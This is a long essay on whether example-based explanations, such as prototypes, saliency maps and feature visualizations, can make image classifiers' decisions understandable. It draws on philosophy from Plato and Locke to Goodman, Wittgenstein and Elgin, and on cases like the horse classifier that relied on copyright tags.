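# Can examples make a model's decisions understandable to someone who does not already understand them?

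## What it means to explain a model's decision by example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Some XAI methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the result. Others replace a complicated model with a simpler one. Example-based explanation shows cases, such as a few typical members of a class or the training images that most influenced a decision. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a separate category of XAI, alongside model-based and feature-based methods.

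Explaining a model's decision by example is appealing because people often explain things to each other this way, and an example needs no mathematics. But an example shows many things at once, and a person who does not know which of them matter may learn nothing from it, or learn something false. Whether examples can help such a person is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one.

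### A classifier that labels birds

To build a program that sorts photographs of birds, its makers collect many thousands of photographs, attach the right label to each ("robin", "wren", "magpie") and feed them to a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. The network turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for every label. After each batch of photographs, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers so that the right labels would score a little higher next time. After many batches, the program labels new photographs well, though nobody wrote down that a robin has a reddish breast. The makers can read every number, but the numbers have no stated meanings, and there are too many for anyone to work out from them why a particular photograph was labelled "robin".

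It is risky to assume that the model relied on the bird's breast just because people do, since it may have relied on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on Waterbirds, a common test that shows waterbirds and landbirds against both water and land. Without further training, CLIP classified 74.5% of the birds correctly on average, but only 51.3% in its worst combination of bird and background, which is close to chance with two possible answers. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Retraining the models on objects pasted onto many random backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst combination above 90%, but Zaazou and Thomas could design this fix only because they already knew that the background was the problem.

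*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a blunter check. The researchers took 1,000 Waterbirds images, blanked out the regions their system had selected as the object, and gave a trained model only what was left. The model still answered correctly for 90.6% and 97.3% of the images in two of the four combinations of bird and scene, but for only 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two. One would expect this pattern from a model that judges the bird by the scene, because it would be right where the two agree and worse than chance where they don't. The model also used the bird itself, since it scored at least 78.1% in every combination when given only the selected regions. A robin classifier trained mostly on photographs from gardens might similarly depend on lawns and feeders, to an unknown degree.

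An example-based explanation of such a classifier could take any of several forms. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, define most of them:

- Similar examples are the training images that lie closest, by some measure of distance, to the photograph in question.
- A counterfactual is the closest image that the model puts in a different class, such as an almost-robin that it labels "flycatcher".
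- A semi-factual is the most distant image that still gets the same label.
- Influential instances are the training images that had the greatest effect on the model.
- Prototypes are a small set of images that represent a class; researchers sometimes add "criticisms", which are, by the definition in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), unrepresentative cases.
- Concept examples are images or patches of images that share one element, for instance a dozen beaks.
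- A feature visualization is an image that a computer generates to activate a chosen part of the network, such as the output for "robin", as strongly as possible.

The approach also applies to language models. The method in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) starts from a ranking of a model's whole training set by influence on a single prediction, and cuts it down to between one and 25 texts, few enough for a person to read. Earlier work summarized in *Comparables XAI* (2026) suggests that users like explanations of this kind, especially users with little technical skill or knowledge of the subject. According to the same summary, the reasoning becomes demanding when each case has many attributes, as houses do for a model that predicts their price.

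A person can like an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Poché and colleagues mention a case in which two objects are both red and round. The person thinks they are similar because of their color, but the model used their shape.

### From the tailor's swatch to the robin

Explaining what went wrong there requires an account of how examples work when they succeed. The most developed account goes back to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), whose stock case is the swatch of cloth in a tailor's shop. Goodman called the swatch's relation to its pattern exemplification, which he summed up as "possession plus reference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, 2005). The swatch has the pattern and, in the shop, also stands for it. By contrast, the word "tweed" refers to tweed without being made of it, while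 a tweed jacket in a wardrobe is made of tweed but refers to nothing.

There is some disagreement about what "reference" means here. Vermeulen, Brun and Baumberger (2009), in *Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification*, argue that attempts to define exemplification in other terms fail, and that the theory should treat it as a basic notion, clear enough to use without a definition. Treating it that way is probably good enough for this report.

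What an example explains depends on which of its features it exemplifies. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman describes a Mrs. Tricias who picks a fabric from a sample book and orders enough for a sofa and chair, insisting that it be exactly like the sample. The shop delivers several hundred small pieces with zigzag edges. Some months later she chooses a cupcake, orders enough for fifty guests, and receives one enormous cake. The swatch is a sample of color and weave but not of size. The cupcake is a sample of size too, though not of having been baked that morning. No list made in advance can settle which features a thing exemplifies. If someone asks what an upholsterer's sample is and Goodman holds up the swatch in answer, it becomes a sample of size and zigzag edges as well.

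Catherine Elgin, a Harvard philosopher who worked with Goodman for many years, carried the idea from art into science and made it part of a theory of understanding. In *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) says that an example must have the feature it exemplifies, which she calls instantiation. A swatch of seersucker, for instance, cannot exemplify herringbone. Exemplification is also selective, because an example has indefinitely many features but exemplifies only a few, and these need not be the most noticeable. The most noticeable feature of a factory process may be its noise, while for a safety inspector it exemplifies a barely detectable weakness to sabotage.

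A thing that exemplifies a feature also comes to stand for everything else that has that feature. Elgin says that an example typifies a class when it exemplifies a feature common to all the members of that class and to nothing else. This is how a scrap of cloth can inform a customer about a whole bolt, and it makes examples useful for learning because it takes the viewer from the thing at hand to things not yet seen. But the viewer has to work out which feature is being exemplified. A swatch might exemplify herringbone in general or this brown and blue herringbone. In a tailor's shop custom settles which, but elsewhere there may be no custom to rely on. In a case from Elgin's *Exemplification*, a naturalist who points at a plant in a field might be offering it as an example of goldenrod, of a native plant, of a certain yellow, or of something that makes people sneeze. Even companions who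 guess "goldenrod" may be unsure how far another plant can differ from this one and still count as goldenrod.

Elgin uses the term stage setting for whatever reduces this uncertainty. In her paint example, a company prints a color card to help customers decide whether they want a certain blue on their woodwork. It could in principle send them to see the same blue in the water of a nuclear reactor, which glows a distinctive and brilliant blue because of Cherenkov radiation. The card works better because it is cheap and stable, it has almost no interesting feature apart from its color, and everybody knows what paint cards are for. Setting the stage takes more work in science. A researcher who wants water to exemplify its own electrical conductivity distills it first, because impurities might carry some of the current in ordinary rainwater.

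Someone might offer a photograph of a robin as an example of what the classifier labels "robin". The photograph shows a reddish breast and face, but also a perch, a pose, a patch of sky and a certain slant of light. If the breast and face are what it exemplifies, the rest is incidental, and the viewer has to tell which is which. The same photograph would exemplify quite different features if it were offered as an example of "birch" because the bird is sitting in one. The viewer also has to work out what class of images the red breast marks off, which might be all the images that the classifier labels "robin", the typical ones, or an odd minority. The viewer can't settle either question from the photograph alone. Custom and careful manufacture make clear what a paint card exemplifies, but neither helps with a photograph that an algorithm has picked from a training set.

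### Samples and exemplars

The philosopher Sara Mann has applied this theory to XAI in the proposal discussed here. She concentrates on understanding why a given classifier assigns certain images to a certain class.

Philosophers commonly hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect and what depends on what, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. This takes more than true beliefs. Someone could memorize the label that the robin classifier gave to each of ten thousand photographs and still have no idea what the labels depend on. Feeling that one understands isn't enough either, since bad explanations can also produce that feeling. Understanding also comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* (Baumberger, 2019) argues that it varies with how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how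 well justified the person's commitment to it is.

Mann ties understanding to an ability, so one could test it. A person who understands the "robin" class can predict whether the classifier will label a new photograph "robin", and whether it will keep that label on an old photograph after a change, such as leaves over the face or snow where the lawn was. The class is whatever the classifier labels "robin", even if an ornithologist would disagree. If the classifier gives that label to an empty lawn with a feeder, a person who understands the classifier will expect it to.

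An explanation by example does not have to be complete, and it could not be, because a modern network depends on more features than a handful of pictures can show. Three pictures can show that a robin's back may be gray, olive or brown, which one picture cannot, but even dozens would leave out a great deal. How much the explanation needs to convey depends on its purpose. For many purposes, it is enough if people can judge the typical cases correctly, even if they get the outliers wrong.

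Her central contrast comes from birdwatching. Imagine someone who wants to know how birdwatchers recognize a species that this person has never seen. A photograph turns up, but the bird in it is an untypical specimen, and several other unfamiliar birds surround it. Then the person opens a field guide, where an artist has drawn a typical specimen, brought out the marks that set the species apart, perhaps with small arrows, and left out nearly everything else. Both pictures are examples of the species. Mann calls an example like the photograph a sample, meaning that people can easily misread it, and an example like the drawing an exemplar, meaning that somebody chose or designed it so that its relevant features stand out. The difference is one of degree, and a sufficiently clear photograph could count as an exemplar. (Elgin applies "exemplar" to anything that exemplifies, so in her vocabulary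 the cluttered photograph would be one as well.)

Mann lists five properties that an exemplar should have. It should highlight the features it exemplifies and play down the others, if possible by leaving them out. Some can't be left out, since a drawn robin must have some size and face in some direction, so the reader needs an instruction to ignore them. The scope of the exemplar should be clear. If the training photographs for a skin-cancer classifier showed mostly light skin, a picture of what it treats as melanoma may not hold for darker skin, and its users need to know this. The features should also be relevant to the reader's question. A developer looking for a fault may need to see a minor feature that would only distract a birdwatcher.

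The fifth property is that the features should be intelligible, by which Mann means that a person could find them again in a new image. People need not already have a word for them. Researchers have found units in image classifiers that respond to a transition from fine to coarse detail across a picture. Nobody consciously sorts objects that way, but a person can understand the feature once somebody points it out.

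By the standards of this list, most existing methods produce samples. Prototypes and influential instances are ordinary photographs, with all their usual clutter. A person who looks at nine prototypes of "robin" concludes that the classifier relies on the red breast, because that is what they already know about robins. If the classifier depends on lawns, all nine photographs may include a lawn, but nothing marks it as the feature that matters. Mann grants that pictures of this sort probably do contain the features the classifier uses, but that seems generous for prototypes. Poché and colleagues observe that most methods select prototypes without using the model. A set chosen that way summarizes the photographs, and can show how the model interprets them only by luck.

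Saliency maps, which color the regions of an image that contributed most to its label, are not usually classed as example-based, but Mann includes them because they also work by exemplifying something. They give the viewer more guidance than a photograph alone, but they mark a region rather than a feature. A highlighted patch over the breast does not show whether the color, the texture or the roundness mattered, and no patch can show that the classifier responded to the brightness of the whole picture. A saliency map also explains only one image, and the viewer cannot tell how far the explanation applies to others.

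Mann ranks feature visualization highest, because an image that a computer builds to activate the "robin" output contains little that is unrelated to that output. With few constraints, however, the procedure produces dreamlike pictures of several partial birds at once, which are hard to compare with any real photograph. Constraints that make the pictures look natural tend to bring inert features back in. Mann still regards these images as close to exemplars. Poché and colleagues disagree and leave generated images out of their survey, arguing that people need realistic examples to interpret them and that generated ones often aren't realistic. Mann thinks realism is often the problem. She based her ranking on an analysis of what each kind of picture could convey and did not test what readers actually took from one, so at least part of the disagreement needs to be settled by experiment.

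The comparison with field guides also raises a problem. Roger Tory Peterson, the ornithologist whose guides Mann has in mind, could leave out the clutter because years of experience with birds had taught him which marks to keep. The makers of the robin classifier have no such experience of what their program depends on, and neither do the people they want to explain it to. If choosing a good example and reading it correctly both require an understanding of the classifier, then examples would seem to help only those who no longer need them.

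## The objection that choosing a good example already takes understanding

Mann raises this objection to her own proposal. An ornithologist can point out a robin's characteristic features only because she already knows them, and whoever makes or picks an exemplar for a classifier seems to need the same kind of knowledge.

Put this way, the objection concerns the person who picks the example. A similar objection applies to the reader, because Mann holds that an example produces understanding only in someone who interprets it correctly. She mentions this problem briefly, to point out that every existing explanation method shares it. That is true, but it doesn't solve the problem.

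### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the selection version runs as follows:

1. An example gives people an understanding of a classification only if it exemplifies the relevant features, which are those that the model's decision depends on and that matter to the question people are asking.
2. Luck aside, an example exemplifies the relevant features only if somebody chose or designed it to do so.
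3. Nobody can choose or design it to do so without already knowing which features are relevant.
4. Anyone who knows which features are relevant understands the classification.
5. So, luck aside, an example gives people an understanding of a classification only if somebody understands it already.

The reading version is about the person at the other end:

1. An example gives a reader an understanding of a classification only if the reader can tell its exemplified features from its inert ones.
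2. Luck aside, a reader can tell them apart only by already knowing which features are relevant.
3. Anyone who knows which features are relevant understands the classification.
4. So, luck aside, an example gives an understanding of a classification only to readers who have it already.

Both arguments are valid, but the selection version has a much weaker conclusion. An ornithologist could accept it and still teach beginners with pictures, because the ornithologist is the "somebody" who already understands. It implies only that an example can't give anyone an understanding of something that nobody understands yet. That would still be a serious loss for XAI, because often even a classifier's makers don't know what it depends on.

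The conclusion of the reading version is that nobody ever learns from an example, however good the teacher. Ordinary experience is strong evidence against this. Customers who know nothing about weaving choose cloth from swatches, and beginners learn birds from field guides. At least one premise must therefore be false in those cases, and it remains to be seen whether the same thing makes it false for someone looking at pictures from a classifier.

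Some of the premises look weak even before that. A tailor's apprentice can cut a good swatch from the end of a bolt without having looked at the weave, so it isn't true in general that only people who know the relevant features can produce an example that shows them. The premise that both versions share, that knowing the relevant features amounts to understanding, is also doubtful on Mann's own account, which ties understanding to the ability to judge new and altered cases. A developer might know that the robin classifier relies on the breast and on something in the background, and still not know how it will classify a robin on snow.

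The words "luck aside" are needed because one person could pick the ideal photograph from the training set at random, and another could look at it and guess right, but neither could tell that they had succeeded. Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a general form of this puzzle. Socrates asks what virtue is, and Meno answers with examples (a man's virtue, a woman's, a child's). Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. Later Meno asks how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that people have no need to inquire into what they know, and cannot inquire into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

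Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only needs reminding. A more common answer today is that searching for something requires knowing some things about it, but not everything. People who have lost their keys know what the keys look like but not where they are. Someone looking for the features relevant to a classifier's label may not know what those features look like either. But they do know that the features affect the label, so they can test a guess by altering the picture.

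### How a child gets the idea of white

Philosophers argued about a closely related problem long before classifiers existed. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), John Locke observes that everything that exists is particular, while most words are general. A child begins with ideas of its nurse and its mother, and the names it uses apply only to those two people. Later it notices that many other things resemble them in shape and in other ways. It then forms a new idea, which it calls "man", by leaving out what is peculiar to Peter and James, Mary and Jane, and keeping what they have in common. Leaving out still more produces "animal". Locke calls this process abstraction and explains the idea of white in much the same way. The mind finds in chalk or snow today the color it found in milk yesterday, and considers that color alone.

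But before anyone can compare the milk with the chalk and the snow, something must have brought those three together, rather than the milk, the cup and the spoon. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in Their Signification?*, points out that the obvious way to group them is by the concept "white", which the comparison was meant to explain. If Locke rejects this answer, he needs another account of how the mind selects the experiences it compares. This closely parallels the selection version, where the problem is also how to assemble the right examples without already knowing what they are examples of.

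Locke's partial answer is that nature makes many things alike, and people sort them by the likeness they observe. However, as Goodman argued, any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, use this point to show that a bare sense of similarity would achieve little. A child who notices that milk and snow are similar in some respect is no closer to the idea of white. The child would have to notice that they are similar in being white, which already requires that idea.

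Laurence and Margolis back this up by going through the ways in which a mind could take in a snowball before it had any idea of white:

- It might register a list of features, such as cold, round, solid and white. But then white is one of the ingredients of the process as well as its product.
- It might register only "this" and "that", as if by pointing. It would then have no basis for grouping two snowballs together.
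- It might register the particular whiteness of this one snowball, which no other object can share. It would then have to recognize that this whiteness resembles another, that this resemblance resembles further resemblances, and so on without end.
- It might take in the cold, round, white snowball as a single unanalyzed whole. With only a hundred basic features it would need a separate representation for each of 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, and it would still have no means of singling out the whiteness.

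They conclude that some general ideas must be innate, but they present this as the best available explanation, not as a proof. They still think abstraction produces broader general ideas, such as that of red, from narrower ones, such as that of one shade of color.

Tillas tries to avoid this circularity with a mechanism that doesn't require a prior concept of similarity. The mind compares each new experience with the ones in memory. It first looks for a very close match, and if it finds none, it lowers the standard a little, several times if necessary. It puts matching experiences in the same mental folder. Once the folder holds enough experiences, and they are varied enough, a further process keeps the features that occur most often.

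This may not remove the circularity, because in Tillas's description the person identifies the new item as a second instance of the kind before the matching begins. A process that keeps whatever is most common is also limited as a way to understand classifiers. Given garden photographs of robins, it would keep the lawn along with the red breast, which summarizes the photographs fairly but doesn't show which of the two the classifier uses.

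### One triangle for all triangles

Locke admitted that some general ideas take effort to form. The general idea of a triangle, he wrote, must be neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), asked readers to check whether they could find such an idea in their own minds. He also doubted that children had to form such an inconsistent idea before they could chat about their sugar-plums and rattles.

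Berkeley proposed instead that an idea of one particular thing becomes general when it stands for all other things of the same sort. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a black line an inch long, and what the geometer proves of that line holds for every line. This is close to what Goodman later called exemplification, because the drawn line is a line and also stands for lines, while its color and length don't matter.

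Berkeley anticipated the question of how a geometer knows which features of an example are irrelevant. Suppose a geometer draws a right-angled triangle with two equal sides and uses it to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Why should this hold for triangles without a right angle? Berkeley answers that the geometer never mentions the triangle's right angle or equal sides in the proof, so it would have worked just as well without them.

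This is a good answer for geometry, where anyone can read the proof to see which features it used. People can also inspect the robin classifier's calculation, but none of its steps are labelled "breast" or "lawn", so they can't simply read off which features the classifier used.

The problem remains outside geometry. A child who uses the image of a snowball to think about white things in general has to attend to its color and ignore its shape and texture. Laurence and Margolis argue that attending to whiteness already requires some way of representing whiteness, and that Berkeley does not explain where this comes from. Tillas adds that nobody can let one thing stand for others of its kind without some standard for what belongs to the kind. Both complaints resemble the reading version of the objection, because the child already has the example but still has to find the right feature in it.

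David Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), praised Berkeley's theory as one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and tried to explain through habit how a single idea can stand for many things. People give one name to things that resemble each other, and afterwards the name calls one of those things to mind, together with a readiness to think of the others. For example, someone who pictures an equilateral triangle might claim that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. Other, overlooked triangles then "immediately crowd in upon us" and show that the claim is false. The same equilateral triangle can serve for thoughts about figures, regular figures or triangles, because each word is tied to a different habit.

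A person with habits like these can readily think of counterexamples, which someone new to a classifier cannot readily do. Hume thought no effort of human understanding could explain why the right ideas come to mind when people need them. He attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which he thought was most perfect in geniuses.

In the same section, he gave a better answer to a smaller question, how people come to notice a feature they could not previously separate from the rest. Someone who sees a white marble globe takes in its color and shape together. When they then see a black marble globe and a white marble cube, they notice that the first globe resembles each in a different way. With a little practice, they can think about its shape by keeping the black globe in mind, and about its color by keeping the white cube in mind. They don't need to be told beforehand to look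 for color and shape.

Laurence and Margolis object that Hume assumes people can register resemblances, which is what he needed to explain. Hume might have answered with his own footnote observing that blue is more like green than like scarlet, even though blue and green share no separable ingredient. On this view, people can simply see that some things are more alike than others, without a concept of the respect in which they are alike. That seems plausible for colors and marble globes. It helps less with classifiers, because two pictures that a network treats alike may not look alike to a person.

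### From human reasoning to explanations of models

When Mann states her objection, she refers to the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), which turns this history into two problems. The first comes from Locke: how can people form an idea of a general category when they have met only particular cases whose features contradict one another? The second comes from Berkeley and Hume, and asks how the mind produces suitable cases to stand for a whole class when it reasons. (Buckner calls any such case an exemplar, so the word does not have Mann's stricter sense here.)

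The second problem is that people who reason about triangles from a few samples need to be sure that they have considered only the aspects of the samples that are relevant to being a triangle, and that the samples are varied enough to represent the class. Buckner argues that this takes some prior way of relating the general category to its cases, and that even an explicit definition would not guarantee success. For centuries almost everyone took the principles of Euclid's geometry to be necessarily true, even though they had the definitions, because the cases they had considered were too much alike. In the nineteenth century, several mathematicians, including Bernhard Riemann, worked out consistent geometries in which some of those principles fail.

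Buckner's question is about human reasoning, and Mann applies it to explanations of models. Buckner asks how the mind moves between particular cases and general ideas, as it evidently does, and proposes an answer that uses deep neural networks as a model of the brain. The title alludes to Hume's magical faculty. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, notes that critics have often accused philosophers like Locke and Hume of appealing to magic at critical points. A critic can object that a theory leaves this kind of gap without claiming that nobody can learn from examples.

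The objection is easier to answer for models than for minds in one way and harder in another. In the cases that Buckner discusses, the same mind produces the triangle and reasons with it. An explanation of a classifier usually involves at least two parties, the people or program that picked the pictures and the person who looks at them. This makes the objection easier to answer, because one party might supply what the other lacks.

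On the other hand, everyone agrees that people do acquire the ideas of white and triangle, so any argument that they couldn't must be wrong somewhere. We can't assume that people can also learn the features of a neural network. Whatever helps a child learn "white", whether innate ideas, a natural sense of which things are alike or the habits that come with a language, may be of little use with a feature that no person has ever needed to notice. The history therefore shows that people can sometimes overcome this kind of circularity, but not that they can do so for a network's features.

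### When the circle is vicious

A process can require some of what it produces and still work. Making sourdough takes some sourdough, but a spoonful is enough to start, and a baker can get it from a neighbor or leave flour and water standing until wild yeast takes hold. The circularity in the objection makes understanding through examples impossible only if the understanding an example requires is the same in content and degree as the understanding it produces, and the same person must have it before using the example. Each of these conditions can be challenged.

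One possible reply is that the person who chooses the example can already have the understanding that the learner lacks. The ornithologist can use a drawing to pass that understanding to the beginner without any circularity. This reply accepts every step of the selection version, including the conclusion that somebody must have understood first, but treats that conclusion as harmless when such a person exists. It may also help with the reading version, because someone who understands the example can add arrows and labels for the learner. But it doesn't help when nobody understands the classifier yet.

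For that situation, Mann replies that nobody needs the understanding in advance, because a procedure can produce the example. People who compute a feature visualization, for instance, need not know what will appear. Like the case of the apprentice with the scissors, this challenges the premise that only someone who knows the relevant features can make an example that shows them. It doesn't answer the reading version of the objection, however, because people still have to look at the image and work out what it exemplifies.

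The remaining possibility is that less understanding is enough, or understanding of something else. A reader who knows what a beak is, or can see that two patches have the same texture, may need nothing more to learn from a well-made example that a classifier relies on beaks or on texture. Laurence and Margolis avoid a circularity in their own account in a similar way, by letting the mind begin with a single shade and arrive at red. Of the three replies, this one bears most directly on the reading version of the objection, because it lets readers bring some understanding to the example without already having all of it. But it assumes that what they bring will help, and knowing about robins may only have misled the person who looked at nine prototypes.

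## Why an example does not say which of its features matter

The reading version of the objection is strongest where the learner has the most help, with a simple example and a teacher who understands it and can point to it. Augustine of Hippo discussed such cases around 389 in *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a dialogue with his teenage son Adeodatus. They ask whether a person can teach the meaning of a word just by showing the thing. Adeodatus suggests that he could explain "walking" by getting up and walking. Augustine asks what he would do if he were already walking when asked, and Adeodatus says he would walk faster. As an essay in Renovatio, the journal of Zaytuna College, retells the scene, he then has to admit that the onlooker might take the word to mean hurrying, or pacing out a distance. Later he notices that someone who watched him cross a room might think "walking" means going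 exactly that far.

Augustine turns these doubts into a dilemma much like Meno's. He argues that people can't learn from a sign if they don't know what it stands for, and have nothing to learn from it if they do. Yet he also describes a case in which showing seems to work, where a man who knows nothing about catching birds follows a fowler out of curiosity and watches him catch one. Adeodatus objects that the man has seen only one catch, not the whole craft. Augustine replies that the man may be intelligent enough to work out the rest. That seems right, but it means the example wasn't enough by itself, and the reply doesn't explain what the man's intelligence added.

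### Two nuts and a chess king

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) contains the best-known modern version of the problem. It starts from a passage in Augustine's *Confessions* that describes a child learning words by noticing what its elders point to. Philosophers call this way of explaining a word ostensive definition. Suppose a teacher points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." Wittgenstein grants that the definition is perfectly exact, but the learner may think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. A learner could also make the opposite mistake and take a name for the group as a numeral, or even take a person's name for the name of a color or a compass point.

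The teacher can prevent the mistake by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", if the learner already understands the word "number". Otherwise, the teacher must explain that word, using other words that might need explaining in turn.

Wittgenstein accepts that pointing can help some learners. "That is called 'sepia'" helps someone who knows that the teacher is explaining a color word. Similarly, "This is the king" explains a chess piece to someone who has learned the rules without ever seeing the pieces. It can also help someone who has never learned any rules as such, but has picked up simple board games by watching and then moved on to harder ones. In both cases, Wittgenstein says, the place for the new word is already prepared. This preparation may be a skill rather than knowledge the learner could state.

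A teacher can use the same gesture to point to a thing's shape, its color or its number, so the learner can't rely on the gesture to guess which one is meant. Wittgenstein shows this by asking his readers to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its color and its number. People sometimes cover a thing's outline with a hand when they attend to its color, or trace the outline when they attend to its shape, but they don't always, and a learner who saw them do so could still misunderstand. How the learner took the definition shows in what they do next, such as what they point to when somebody asks for a circle. Mann's test of understanding is similar, since it asks people to judge new cases.

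Someone who sees a photograph captioned "robin" is in a worse position than the pupil with the nuts, who may not know what sort of thing the teacher is naming. The viewer thinks they know, because "robin" is the name of a bird, so they look at the bird. If the classifier depends on lawns, the caption has led them to look at the wrong part of the photograph.

### Similar in what respect?

Adding more examples does not solve this problem. A viewer shown a dozen pictures of robins can look for what they have in common, but any dozen pictures share many features, so the viewer still cannot tell from the pictures alone which of those features matter.

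Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, makes this point with luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape, size and color, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. He also imagines three glasses, two with colorless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so to a thirsty person who knows this, the first and third are more alike.

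A statement that two things are similar is incomplete until it specifies in what respect. But then the word "similar" adds nothing, because saying that two bags are similar in both being heavy is just saying that both are heavy. Goodman concludes that similarity, as philosophers use it, tends either to disappear when analyzed or "to require for its explanation just what it purports to explain". This is a very general form of the reading version of the objection. Telling a viewer to look for the similarity among twelve pictures does not tell them which features to look at.

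The same goes for predicting what comes next. Goodman draws a graph with a few points on a straight line. Those points also lie on many curves, so wherever the next point falls, it will be like the earlier ones in lying on some curve with them. He can therefore assure his readers that the future will be like the past, but he can't tell them in what way. Someone who has seen twelve pictures that the classifier labels "robin" can likewise be sure that the thirteenth will resemble them, without knowing which features it will share.

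### The ugly duckling

Counting shared features cannot show that two robins are more alike than a robin and a teapot if every feature counts equally. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and named the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Suppose that pictures differ in only two ways: the bird has a red breast or it doesn't, and there is a lawn or there isn't. That gives four kinds of picture:

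- A: red breast and lawn
- B: red breast, no lawn
- C: lawn, no red breast
- D: neither

A predicate is anything one can say about a picture using these two features and the words "and", "or" and "not". Two predicates that are true of exactly the same kinds of picture count as one, since otherwise people could create new resemblances by rewording old ones. A predicate is therefore determined by whether it is true of A, of B, of C and of D. Every combination of these four yes/no answers is possible, because one can list the kinds one wants and join them with "or". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. One is true of no picture ("has a red breast and doesn't have one"), and one is true of all of them.

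For a predicate to be true of both A and B, the first two answers must be yes. The answers for C and D are still free, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates that A and B share. Nothing in this reasoning depends on having picked A and B, so any two different kinds share exactly four. That includes A and D, which seem to have nothing in common:

| Predicates true of both A and B | Predicates true of both A and D |
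|---|---|
| has a red breast | has both features or neither |
| has a red breast or a lawn | has a red breast or no lawn |
| has a red breast or no lawn | has a lawn or no red breast |
| has a red breast or doesn't | has a red breast or doesn't |

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives the general proof. With *n* basic kinds there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> predicates, and any two kinds share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> of them. Suppose we measure resemblance by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number true of at least one of the two. In the small case, each pair of pictures shares four predicates, and another four are true of each picture alone, so the result for every pair is 4/12, or one third. The result is the same for any finite number of kinds. A duckling would then resemble a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another.

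Logic alone can't rule out "has both features or neither" as a real feature, though most people would reject it and are probably right. If we call a picture "matched" when it has both features or neither, and take "red breast" and "matched" as the basic features, then "lawn" becomes the contrived one, because a picture has a lawn if it is both red-breasted and matched, or neither. Goodman had invented a similar word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the emeralds alone which word to use for predicting the next one. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) covers both grue and the ugly duckling with one general theorem.

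One could try to avoid this result by recognizing fewer properties, but Blumson considers several ways of doing so and finds that many fail. Counting only properties that something actually has leaves the ratio at one third. Counting only the most specific descriptions (here A, B, C and D themselves) makes it zero for every pair, because two different kinds never share one. Blumson instead keeps counting but weights properties by how natural or important they are. A is then most like B if a red breast counts for a lot and everything else for little, but most like C if the lawn counts for a lot.

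The theorem shows that the weights given to features have to come from something other than the pictures and logic. It doesn't rule out learning from examples, since people do weight some features more than others. But a classifier has its own weights, in that changing some features alters the label and changing others doesn't. A viewer who brings the wrong weights will find real similarities that have nothing to do with the label.

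### The horses with a copyright tag

This can happen to people who know the subject well. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier, which used an older technique than deep neural networks, was good at recognizing horses. The researchers made saliency maps, which showed the parts of each photograph that had counted in favor of "horse". In many photographs the important part was a corner containing a small copyright tag, rather than the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag.

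The researchers then checked whether the tag mattered. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the label changed from "car" to "horse". The high test score had not revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

A viewer given nine of these horse photographs as examples would probably look at the legs and the mane, just as the person given nine prototypes of "robin" settled on the red breast. Years of looking at pictures have also taught people to ignore small print in the corner. Someone who had never seen a horse would know less about the subject but would have no reason to ignore the tag. Mann warns that people tend to assume classifiers sort things as they themselves do, and in this case the better a person's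 own way of sorting is, the more natural that mistake becomes. Experiments are needed to show how often real readers make it.

The objection refers only to "understanding" that the reader must already have, but the horse case involves three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the subject, here horses, which misled the imagined viewer but is still needed to see that relying on a tag is a fault. The second is knowledge of the model, including where its training photographs came from and what sort of pattern it can pick up. A person who knew that many of the horse photographs came from one source might have suspected the tag without any maps. The third is knowledge of the explanation method. The researchers had to know that a bright patch on a saliency map marks a contribution to the score and is not just a striking part of the picture. A viewer of prototypes needs to know whether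 anybody used the model to select them.

The researchers did not know in advance that the tag was the relevant feature. They learned it from the saliency maps and confirmed it by cutting out and pasting in the tag. When they used a computer to group the maps by similarity, some groups centered on the horse and rider, others on the tag, and another on wooden hurdles and other things that go with riding. A person who had learned only about the tag would therefore still misjudge many photographs.

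### Quine's innate standards

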